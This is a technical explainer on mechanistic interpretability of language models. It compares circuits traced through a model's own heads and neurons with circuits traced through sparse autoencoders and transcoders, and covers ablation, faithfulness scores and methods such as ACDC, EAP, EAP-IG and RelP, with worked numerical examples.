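# Explaining a language model by its own circuits or through sparse autoencoders: faithfulness, cost and failure modes

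## Circuits, surrogates and what "faithful" means

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the numbers inside a neural network to try to work out how it produces its outputs. Much of their work on language models involves finding circuits. A circuit is a small subgraph of the model's computation (some of its parts and the connections between them) that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject.

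Some researchers trace circuits through the model's own attention heads, MLP layers or single neurons. Others first train a surrogate, a second network that stands in for a piece of the model. They then trace the circuit through the surrogate's units, which people find easier to read. Both approaches produce a diagram of what influences what, which can look convincing and still be wrong about the model.

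### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, a running total at each token position to which every later layer adds something. Each layer has two parts. In the attention part, several heads work in parallel, and each head copies information from some token positions to others. The MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron") then transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as

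$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and the formula leaves out a rescaling step called normalisation. Circuit work depends on this sum. Because every component adds its output to the same vector, a researcher can take out one contribution, or put a different one in its place, and let the rest of the model run as before.

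Inside an MLP layer the calculation is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the residual vector into a much longer one. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each entry separately. In the original transformer, $\sigma$ was ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The down-projection $W_2$ then brings the result back to the width of the residual stream. Newer models such as Llama 3 use a more elaborate version that also expands the vector and then shrinks it.

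A neuron, in the usual sense, is one entry of the long vector, after $\sigma$ and before the down-projection. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use the word more broadly for any single coordinate of an activation vector, whether or not a nonlinear function produced it. Their neurons therefore include coordinates of the MLP's output, after the down-projection. The difference matters because $\sigma$ works entry by entry, which gives the coordinates before the down-projection a special status in the layer's arithmetic. Researchers call these coordinates a privileged basis. The coordinates after the down-projection have no such status, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and get the same model with a completely different set of "neurons". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the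 Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons underrated neurons partly because they used the coordinates after the down-projection.

### Why neurons seemed unreadable

The main reason to train surrogates is that many neurons do not stand for one recognisable thing. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic when it is strongly active for at least two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects behaviour connected with both. Polysemantic neurons make poor nodes for an explanation, because learning that one matters on a given prompt does not show which of its roles it is playing.

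The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Each concept gets its own direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which one number, $h$, has to store two concepts. Each concept is independently present (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise absent (0), and $h$ is the first value minus the second. A decoder that reads a positive $h$ as the first concept, a negative $h$ as the second and zero as neither is right whenever at most one concept is present. It is wrong only when both are present, because $h$ is then $1 - 1 = 0$, the same as when both are absent. With $p = 0.01$ that happens on one input in ten thousand, and the expected squared error over both concepts is $2p^2 = 0.0002$. Storing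 one concept perfectly and always guessing "absent" for the other gives an error of $p = 0.01$, fifty times as much.

Storing more concepts than there are dimensions in this way requires the nonlinear decoder. The best linear decoder recovers only half the variance of each concept, however rare the concepts are. MLP layers contain nonlinear functions, and most concepts are absent from most texts, so a language model could plausibly do the same thing thousands of times over. This would produce polysemantic neurons. It would also suggest a way to interpret them. If an activation vector is the sum of a few directions from a very large collection, one could learn the collection and describe the activation by the directions it contains.

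The argument has a gap, because polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues give a simple example in which two neurons each represent one concept, and the representation is then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons are now active for both concepts, but the concepts' directions are still at right angles and there are still as many neurons as concepts. Barez and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons have appeared in small networks with more neurons than they needed, and that methods for learning dictionaries of directions can return interpretable results even without superposition. Shi and colleagues also describe a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the examples that most activate a random direction form a coherent pattern about as often as those that most activate a trained neuron, which suggests that a direction can easily look meaningful. Superposition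 remains a hypothesis for large language models, and nobody has measured how much of their polysemanticity it accounts for. The practical case for surrogates doesn't depend on superposition, only on neurons being hard to interpret and something else being easier.

### Circuits and ablation

Formally, one run of a model is a directed graph. Its nodes are units of computation, and its edges are the routes by which one unit's output reaches another. A circuit is a small subset of these nodes and edges. In an in-model circuit, the nodes are attention heads, MLP layers or neurons, and Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. Some circuits describe a single prompt, while others describe a task, which in practice means averaging over a dataset of similar prompts. Some algorithms for choosing the nodes test components one at a time, and others use gradients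 to estimate the importance of all components at once.

All of them rely on some version of ablation, which means overwriting a node's activation, running the rest of the model, and seeing what changes. The choice of replacement value matters a good deal.

The simplest way to remove a node is to set its value to zero. If the node never takes that value in normal use, the later layers receive an input unlike anything from training, and any resulting errors may come more from that unusual input than from the loss of the node. Replacing the value with its average over a dataset disrupts the model less, because it keeps what is common to all the prompts and removes only what distinguishes this one. Marks and colleagues compute a separate average for each token position, which preserves even more of the common structure.

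The remaining option is to swap in the node's value from another prompt, usually under the name activation patching. Marks and colleagues illustrate it with "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let the metric $m$ be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". Run the model on the plural prompt and save the value of one neuron, $a_{\text{patch}}$. Then run it on the singular prompt, overwrite the neuron with the saved value, and measure the indirect effect:

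$$\mathrm{IE} = m\left(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\right) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

A large value means that the neuron helps to carry grammatical number. A value near zero does not show that the neuron is unimportant, because the two prompts differ only in number. A neuron that helps the model to expect a verb, whether singular or plural, and has the same activation on both prompts will seem to have no effect. The same node can therefore look important under zero ablation and unimportant under a swap, so a circuit's score depends on the ablation used.

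### Surrogates and their leftovers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature, unlike a neuron, stands for one thing. Marks and colleagues use dictionaries with 64 times as many features as the vector has dimensions. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output using sparse features, so it replaces the layer's calculation, whereas an SAE only redescribes a vector. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) trained transcoders on language models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that they did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and readability.

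Neither kind of surrogate reconstructs its target exactly. The SAEs of Marks and colleagues left between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance unexplained. Adding the missing part back as an error node makes the sum exact and leaves the model's output unchanged, but part of the computation then runs through a node that nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, instead trace circuits in a replacement model, in which transcoders replace all the MLP layers.

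### Scoring a circuit

To score a circuit, researchers first choose a number that captures the behaviour. A common choice is the logit difference. Logits are the scores that a model gives to each possible next token, and the logit difference is the score of the right token minus the score of a wrong one. The next step is to measure it, averaged over many prompts, in four conditions: in the full model, $m(M)$; with every node ablated, $m(\varnothing)$; with everything outside the circuit ablated, $m(C)$; and with the circuit ablated and the rest intact, $m(M \setminus C)$. Marks and colleagues combine these into two scores, and Arora and colleagues follow them:

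$$\text{faithfulness score} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{circuit completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, which falls to 0.5 when every node is ablated. The circuit alone reaches 3.3, and the rest of the model reaches 1.2. The faithfulness score is then $(3.3 - 0.5)/(4.0 - 0.5) = 2.8/3.5 = 0.80$, so the circuit alone preserves four fifths of the behaviour. Circuit completeness is $(1.2 - 0.5)/3.5 = 0.7/3.5 = 0.20$, which means a fifth of the behaviour remains when the circuit is removed.

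The ideal faithfulness score is 1 and the ideal completeness score is 0. The name "completeness" is confusing for a quantity that should be small, and Barez and colleagues use the same word for how much of a behaviour the chosen components explain, where higher is better. The two scores add up to 1 here only by coincidence. If the model without the circuit had reached 3.0, completeness would be 0.71 while faithfulness stayed at 0.80, because both the circuit and the rest of the model could do the task. Such backup routes are common enough in language models that a faithfulness score alone can make a circuit look better than it is.

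The score can mislead in other ways too. If some of the ablated parts were working against the right answer, the circuit alone may beat the full model and score above 1. Averaging also hides variation between prompts. A circuit that reached 5.5 on half of them and 1.1 on the other half would still average 3.3 and score 0.80. Scores also depend on whether the baseline is subtracted. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency and necessity, which measure much the same things, without subtracting $m(\varnothing)$. Their formulas give a sufficiency of 0.83 and a necessity of 0.70 for the example, whereas the completeness score above implied that the model loses 0.80 of the behaviour. Because of differences like this, scores from different papers are often not comparable.

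Scores mean little without the circuit's node count, because the whole model, treated as a circuit, scores a perfect 1 and 0 but explains nothing. For one grammatical task, Marks and colleagues wanted a circuit small enough to label by hand, so they raised the threshold for including a node until 86 nodes were left. That circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.21.

### What "faithful" can mean

Outside circuit research, "faithful" has a broader use. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes up the distinction and adds that any check on an explanation must be able to refute it. Some methods would have failed such a check badly. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that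 certain explanation techniques give the same output even after the model's weights are replaced with random numbers.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers can check faithfulness only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can differ between tasks and models. In the literature on circuits, "faithfulness" is used for at least three questions.

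The faithfulness score measures whether the explanation reproduces the model's output, which is usually what people mean when they report that a replacement model agrees with the original. Many proposed circuits partly fail this test. But it checks only the final output, so a table of memorised answers could pass it on any fixed set of prompts.

**Does it predict the effect of interventions?** If a node carries the information that the subject is plural, then changing that node should change the verb by roughly the amount the diagram implies. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds a formal definition around this idea. To count as faithful, an attribution (an assignment of importance scores) must predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance. The model must also have been trained on the perturbed states that the interventions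 create, or under a penalty designed for them. Taken strictly, this second condition would rule out most ablation experiments on ordinary language models, which are not normally trained with parts overwritten. That seems too severe for a field with little other evidence, but the concern behind it is fair and is the same one that applies to zero ablation.

An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it follows the same intermediate steps as the model. Olah (2025) uses this term in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, and compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list and the list does not reveal which one was used. Olah thinks the field took on this problem, without quite noticing, when it moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what an activation contains in terms of a set of directions, and an accurate description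 will not mislead the reader about the contents. A transcoder describes a calculation, and it can get the right results by a different calculation from the model's.

A single-layer transcoder can stray only so far from the model's own mechanism, because it has to match the model's real activations after every layer. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after each step would probably be the same algorithm. Even so, Olah constructs a small case in which a transcoder diverges. Cross-layer transcoders have more room to diverge because their features can write to many later layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports that, in a toy model with a known mechanism, these transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps and still match the model's behaviour.

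Behavioural testing alone cannot settle whether a surrogate is faithful. In the discussion under a LessWrong post on the same work, one commenter suggested that faithfulness means the surrogate still agrees with the model on data unlike its training data. Another replied that two models might both multiply arbitrary numbers perfectly but use different methods, and then no input would tell them apart. Intervening on their internals could, but only at the points where someone thinks to intervene. Shi and colleagues accordingly rank three kinds of evidence. The weakest is preserving the model's behaviour, the next is changing that behaviour by intervening on the claimed pathway, and the strongest is predicting internal and behavioural effects that the account was not fitted to.

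*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses almost the same levels of comparison to study a related problem, when an open language model can stand in for a closed one. It compares the two models' predictions, then their attributions under the same perturbations, then their internal mechanisms. The critical failure it describes is when two models give the same answers but different parts of the input drive them.

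### The trade-off

An in-model circuit has no reconstruction error because its nodes are the model's own activations and ablations act on the model itself. It cannot contain a node that the model lacks, but it can still be a bad explanation if it leaves out a backup route or depends on a particular choice of ablation. Its weakness is that the nodes may be uninterpretable. Marks and colleagues consider attention heads and neurons too polysemantic for many practical uses, but Arora and colleagues dispute this for neurons before the down-projection.

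A surrogate's nodes are usually easier to label, but the labels may not describe what the original model computes. Arora and colleagues object to the error terms, the cost of training, and the tendency of learned features to split one concept among several units. Olah worries more that the surrogate will show the wrong mechanism, which would defeat the purpose of the explanation, whereas a clumsy but true account is only harder to read. A wrong mechanism is also harder to notice. Readers can tell when a neuron is unreadable, and an error node visibly marks a gap in the explanation, but a step that exists only in the surrogate has a label as clear as all the others.

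## Tracing a circuit through the model's own parts

Most methods for tracing in-model circuits automate steps that researchers first took by hand, and one early study shows nearly all of them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A person could find it by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and giving the one that is left. Because GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, the result is now more useful as a worked example of the procedure than as a finding about language models.

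### The indirect-object circuit by hand

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Across 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

They also gave each prompt a partner with no repeated name. They kept the sentence and replaced its names with three unrelated ones, as in "Then, Anna and Peter went to the store. Susan gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but there is no right answer. These partner prompts supplied both the activations to swap in and the average activations used for ablation. Averages over the original prompts would not have worked. Every original prompt repeats a name, so the averages would still have carried the information that some name was repeated, which is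 half of the solution.

Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for everything downstream. It can show that a head matters but not which later component uses it. Wang and colleagues therefore used path patching, which changes only what one head sends directly to a chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again with all heads frozen at their original outputs, except the sender, which gets its output from the partner prompt. The MLP layers recompute as usual. Record what arrives at the receiver.
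3. Run the original prompt once more, insert the recorded value at the receiver only, and let everything after it run normally.

The change in the logit difference measures how important that one path is. Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. The heads with the largest direct positive effect on the logits were 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero). These heads attend strongly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers.

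Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". An attention head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each token it can read from. How well the query matches each key determines the attention pattern, which sets how much information (in the form of value vectors) the head copies from each token. Wang and colleagues made the name movers' queries the new receiver and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that strongly affected them. When they patched those paths, the name movers attended more to the first "John". Tracing back one more step, they found heads that detect the repetition of "John".

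| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition, by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
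| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Support the answer mainly when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues also worked out what the S-inhibition heads transmit. They patched in outputs from prompts in which the position of the first "John", the identity of the repeated name, or both were altered. A simple sum described the results well:

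$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Each $S$ is 1 when its signal is intact and −1 when inverted, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the name is random. The heads mainly pass on the repeated name's position and, to a lesser extent, which name it is. With both signals inverted, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" nearly as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

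These 26 heads reached 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference when every other head was ablated. That figure does not subtract the fully ablated baseline, so it cannot be compared directly with later faithfulness scores. It also depends on the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left intact. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them destroyed the behaviour.

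When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads made up for the loss. To test for more hidden structure of this kind, they removed the same subset of heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the two. The two behaved alike when the subsets were random or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst subsets found some where they differed by as much as 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads matched the intact model's output about as well as the full circuit did, so a close match is little evidence that a circuit is complete.

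The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about Mary in the middle of the prompt, and the model rated "John" more likely than "Mary" on 23 per cent of prompts, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. They concede that someone could have thought of this change to the prompt without the circuit.

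### Removing edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual workflow as three steps: choosing a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, choosing the units that will serve as nodes, and patching repeatedly until only the necessary parts remain. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates the last step.

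ACDC begins with the whole graph $G$ and a working copy $H$. It visits the nodes from the output back to the input and tries to delete each edge leading into the current node. Deleting an edge means giving it the value it has on the partner prompt. The algorithm compares output distributions using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical. An edge goes for good if

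$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $H_{\text{new}}$ is $H$ without that edge and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had already identified. Other results depended heavily on the settings. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, ACDC did badly when it replaced activations with those from partner prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it set activations to zero. In one case, the order in which it tried the edges changed the result.

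Redundancy is one reason the order in which ACDC tests edges can affect the circuit it finds. If either of two routes is enough to produce the behaviour, ACDC can delete the one it tests first because the other still works, but it must then keep the other. The resulting circuit reproduces the output but omits half of the mechanism. Testing each edge separately against the intact model is worse here, because neither route seems to matter and both are removed.

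### Estimating the effects with gradients

ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge it tests. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effects from a gradient, which gives the rate at which the metric changes as each activation changes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges. For an edge from component $u$ to a later component $v$, the score is

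$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to v) = \left(a_u^{\text{patch}} - a_u\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \mathrm{in}_v}$$

Here $a_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt, $a_u^{\text{patch}}$ is its output on the partner prompt, and $\mathrm{in}_v$ is the input to $v$. The formula works because the residual stream is a sum, so a change in $u$'s output changes $v$'s input by the same amount (ignoring normalisation). If patching would lower $u$'s output by 2 in a direction where the metric rises by 0.3 per unit, the score is −0.6. Edge attribution patching (EAP) keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

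EAP approximates a curved function with a straight line, often poorly. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, Syed and colleagues found that its estimates explained only about a quarter of the variance in the true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Even so, EAP matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. A crude ranking may be enough to pick out the few edges that matter among thousands. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard, and they recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain.

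EAP can also fail because of saturation. Suppose the metric depends on an activation $a$ as $\min(a, 1)$, which rises with $a$ up to 1 and then stays flat. On the original prompt $a = 3$, and on the partner $a = 0$. Patching changes the metric from 1 to 0, but the slope at $a = 3$ is zero, so EAP gives a score of zero. With the KL divergence as the metric, every edge scores zero, because the divergence is at its minimum when the model is intact and all its gradients are zero there.

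Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this by borrowing integrated gradients, a method for scoring the importance of a network's inputs. Their version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $n$ blends of the two prompts:

$$\left(a_u^{\text{patch}} - a_u\right)^{\top} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial\, m\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{n}(z - z')\right)}{\partial\, \mathrm{in}_v}$$

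where $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings (the starting vectors) of the original and partner prompts. In the example above, if $a$ moves in step with the blend, five steps test it at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. Only the first point has a slope of 1, so the average slope is 0.2 and the score is $-3 \times 0.2 = -0.6$. The true effect is −1. More steps would come closer, but Hanna and colleagues found five sufficient in practice.

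Hanna and colleagues tested the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges when the nodes are heads and MLP layers. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges, because EAP scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer too low, and the rest of the circuit could do little without it. EAP-IG found that edge and did far better. On the indirect-object task, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness score of about 0.6, measured by logit difference, while circuits from true patching passed 0.8. The researchers also found that a circuit could share most of its nodes with a known one and still fail to reproduce the behaviour, which weakens the case for judging a method by overlap, as earlier work had done.

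A more recent refinement changes how the gradients are weighted. EAP-IG gives every gradient along the path equal weight, as though the activation moved at a steady pace, but activations can stay still for most of the path and then jump. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead weight each gradient by how far the activation actually moves at that point:

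$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{\partial m(x^k)}{\partial a}\left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right)$$

Here $x^k$ is the $k$-th blend and $a^k$ is the activation on it. Wu and colleagues prove that if the output is a sum of separate branches, this score, called conductance, always ranks the branches by their true patching effects, while the equal-weight score can get the order wrong. Their circuits also vary less when they resample the prompts.

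### Heads, layers or neurons

These algorithms work with nodes of any size, so the researcher has to choose the size. A head is a natural unit for movement between tokens, but its role can vary with the context. For example, researchers first described induction heads as copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, but in the indirect-object circuit their output mainly indicates the position of the first "John". An MLP layer is a coarser unit, and a diagram with "MLP 7" as a node shows almost nothing about what happens inside the layer. The choice also affects how sparse a circuit looks. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads are 18 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 small, but only 1.1 per cent of the nodes if each head counts separately at each token position.

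Tracing single neurons gives much more detail but produces much larger graphs. Before scoring edges between neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues kept only the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which still left up to half a million possible edges per prompt.

For MLP layers, the coordinates before the down-projection are a better choice than those after it because the activation function acts on each one separately, which makes them a privileged basis. For example, if two neurons have inputs $(1, -1)$, ReLU turns them into $(1, 0)$. If the inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The layer's output therefore depends on which axes ReLU is applied along.

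A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. Arora and colleagues' measurements suggest that it makes a large practical difference. On subject-verb agreement, circuits built from the coordinates before the down-projection were about 100 times smaller than those built from the coordinates after it, with similar scores. Importance was also spread more unevenly across the earlier coordinates, with more extreme values, so a short list of neurons captured more of the total effect.

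### RelP on single neurons

For their main results, Arora and colleagues scored neurons with RelP (relevance patching). Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues developed the same method at about the same time and named it in *RelP* (2025). The method keeps the form of attribution patching but replaces the ordinary gradient with one from a simplified copy of the model. The simplification rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs.

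For one prompt, the copy computes exactly the same activations as the original. The differences appear only in the backward pass, which treats certain quantities as constants:

- **Attention patterns.** The weights with which each head copies from other tokens stay fixed, so only the copied values can change.
- **Normalisation.** This step divides each vector by a measure of its size. RelP fixes the divisor.
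- **The activation function.** Llama 3 uses SiLU, which multiplies its input $g$ by $s(g) = 1/(1 + e^{-g})$. RelP fixes $s(g)$ and lets only $g$ vary.
- **Multiplication inside the MLP.** In Llama 3 a neuron's activation is $g\,s(g)\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are two different linear readings of the layer's input. Even with $s(g)$ fixed, this is a product of two varying quantities. Doubling the input quadruples the result, and multiplying the gradient by the input counts the neuron's activation twice. The half rule divides the gradient by two to correct for this.

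One backward pass through the copy then gives a score for every neuron $v$:

$$\mathrm{RelP}(v) = \left(v(x) - v(x')\right)\frac{\partial\, m_{\text{copy}}(x)}{\partial v}$$

where $x$ is the original prompt and $x'$ its partner. The subtraction runs in the opposite direction from the patching formulas above, so a positive score means that the neuron supports the answer. If there is no partner prompt, Arora and colleagues use zero for $v(x')$.

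To see what the rules do, suppose an early neuron has activation $v = 2$ and is the only input to a later neuron, with $g = v$ and $u = 1.5v$. The later neuron adds half of its activation to the logit difference. Since $s(2) = 0.881$, the later neuron's activation is $2 \times 0.881 \times 3 = 5.28$, and it contributes 2.64. Setting $v$ to zero would remove that whole contribution, so the early neuron's true effect is 2.64.

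The ordinary gradient of the contribution with respect to $v$ is 2.96, which gives a score of $2 \times 2.96 = 5.91$, more than twice the true effect. Fixing $s(g)$ lowers the gradient to 2.64 and the score to 5.28. The half rule then halves the gradient to 1.32 and the score to exactly 2.64.

The agreement is exact only because the comparison is with zero. If $v$ is 1 on the partner prompt, the contribution there is $0.5 \times 1 \times 0.731 \times 1.5 = 0.55$, so patching lowers the logit difference by 2.09. RelP gives $1 \times 1.32 = 1.32$, which is 0.77 too low, and the ordinary gradient gives 2.96, which is 0.87 too high. The rules guarantee that the scores add up properly from layer to layer, but whether the scores also predict the effect of patching has to be tested.

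In larger models, attribution patching often estimates the effects of activation patching poorly. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching (RelP) with true activation patching on the indirect-object task across eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, while RelP had 0.956. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. RelP's advantage also depends on the model and the choice of nodes. On a benchmark in which the nodes were heads and whole MLP layers of Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues' best variant of RelP only tied on average with plain edge attribution patching (EAP).

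Edges between neurons need a further calculation. Arora and colleagues differentiate the target neuron's activation with respect to the source neuron's, and block the gradient through any MLP layers in between so that only the direct effect counts. They then scale the result by the target's own importance:

$$\mathrm{Flow}(s \to t) = \frac{v_s\,\partial v_t / \partial v_s}{v_t}\;\mathrm{RelP}(t)$$

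If the source supplies 30 per cent of the target's activation and the target adds 2.0 to the metric, the edge carries 0.6.

A neuron circuit traced with frozen attention patterns can show what information moved between tokens, but not why the heads moved that information rather than something else. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. If the attention patterns are held constant, no gradient flows through the name movers' queries, so this route receives no attribution.

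### What happens on the original model

Arora and colleagues call their simplified copy a "replacement model", but it contains no transcoders and needs no training. They use it only to choose the nodes and edges. To test the chosen circuit, they return to the original model, with its attention, normalisation and activation functions working normally, and set everything outside the circuit to its average value. If RelP has left out an important neuron, the faithfulness score should fall, unless a backup route compensates for the loss.

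In-model circuits and circuits traced through surrogates therefore both rely on approximation. Ameisen and colleagues also hold attention patterns and normalisation fixed when they trace influence between transcoder features. The difference is that RelP's nodes are neurons in the model itself, while transcoder features are part of the surrogate. RelP's estimate of how much a neuron matters may still be wrong.

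## Tracing a circuit through autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers must train a surrogate before they can trace a circuit through it. The surrogate's features become the nodes of the circuit, so the training loss strongly influences what the explanation can contain.

### What a sparse autoencoder learns

An SAE has one hidden layer, whose units are the features. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the embeddings, attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, an open language model with 70 million parameters. For an activation vector $x$, each SAE computes

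$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_E(x - b_D) + b_E\right) \qquad \hat{x} = W_D f + b_D$$

The encoder $W_E$ measures how strongly each feature is present. The decoder $W_D$ has one column $v_i$ for each feature, always of length 1, and adds these columns up in proportion to the activations $f_i$. The two $b$ terms are constant offsets. Whatever the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ misses is the error $\epsilon$, so that

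$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b_D + \epsilon$$

Training minimises a sum of two terms:

$$L = \|\hat{x} - x\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the feature activations, so every unit of activation increases the loss and the SAE learns to leave most features at zero. Marks and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 and trained on about two billion tokens.

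The penalty makes the reconstruction less accurate even when the dictionary contains exactly the right direction. Suppose $x$ is twice the direction of one feature, with no offset. Setting $f = 2$ would reconstruct it perfectly, but the loss $(2 - f)^2 + 0.1f$ is lowest at $f = 1.95$, and the remaining 0.05 becomes part of the error. Many newer SAEs use a different activation function, JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise outputs zero.

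Some features also stop activating during training and never recover. Marks and colleagues reset such features every 25,000 steps. In the finished SAEs, 12 to 45 per cent of features activated at least once in a batch of 512 tokens, though a batch that small would miss many rare features.

This loss does not depend on what the later layers do with $x$. A direction can help the SAE reconstruct activations even if the model does not use it, so a readable feature belongs in a circuit only if it affects the output.

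### Sparse feature circuits

To measure those effects, Marks and colleagues run the model with each $x$ written as the sum above. This doesn't change any values, but it makes the feature activations and the error separate quantities that can serve as nodes. Each feature at a token position is one node, and the whole error vector at that position is another.

Marks and colleagues hold the error, $x - \hat{x}$, constant when they compute a feature's gradient. If the gradient flowed through the error, raising a feature's activation would raise $\hat{x}$ and lower the error by the same amount. The two changes would cancel, and every feature would appear to have no effect.

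They score each node with integrated gradients, using ten steps between its values on the original and partner prompts. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most nodes, but it underestimated the effects of the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. A node stays in the circuit if its average score, ignoring the sign, exceeds a threshold. They test edges in a similar way, counting only the upstream node's direct effect on the downstream node and holding everything in between constant.

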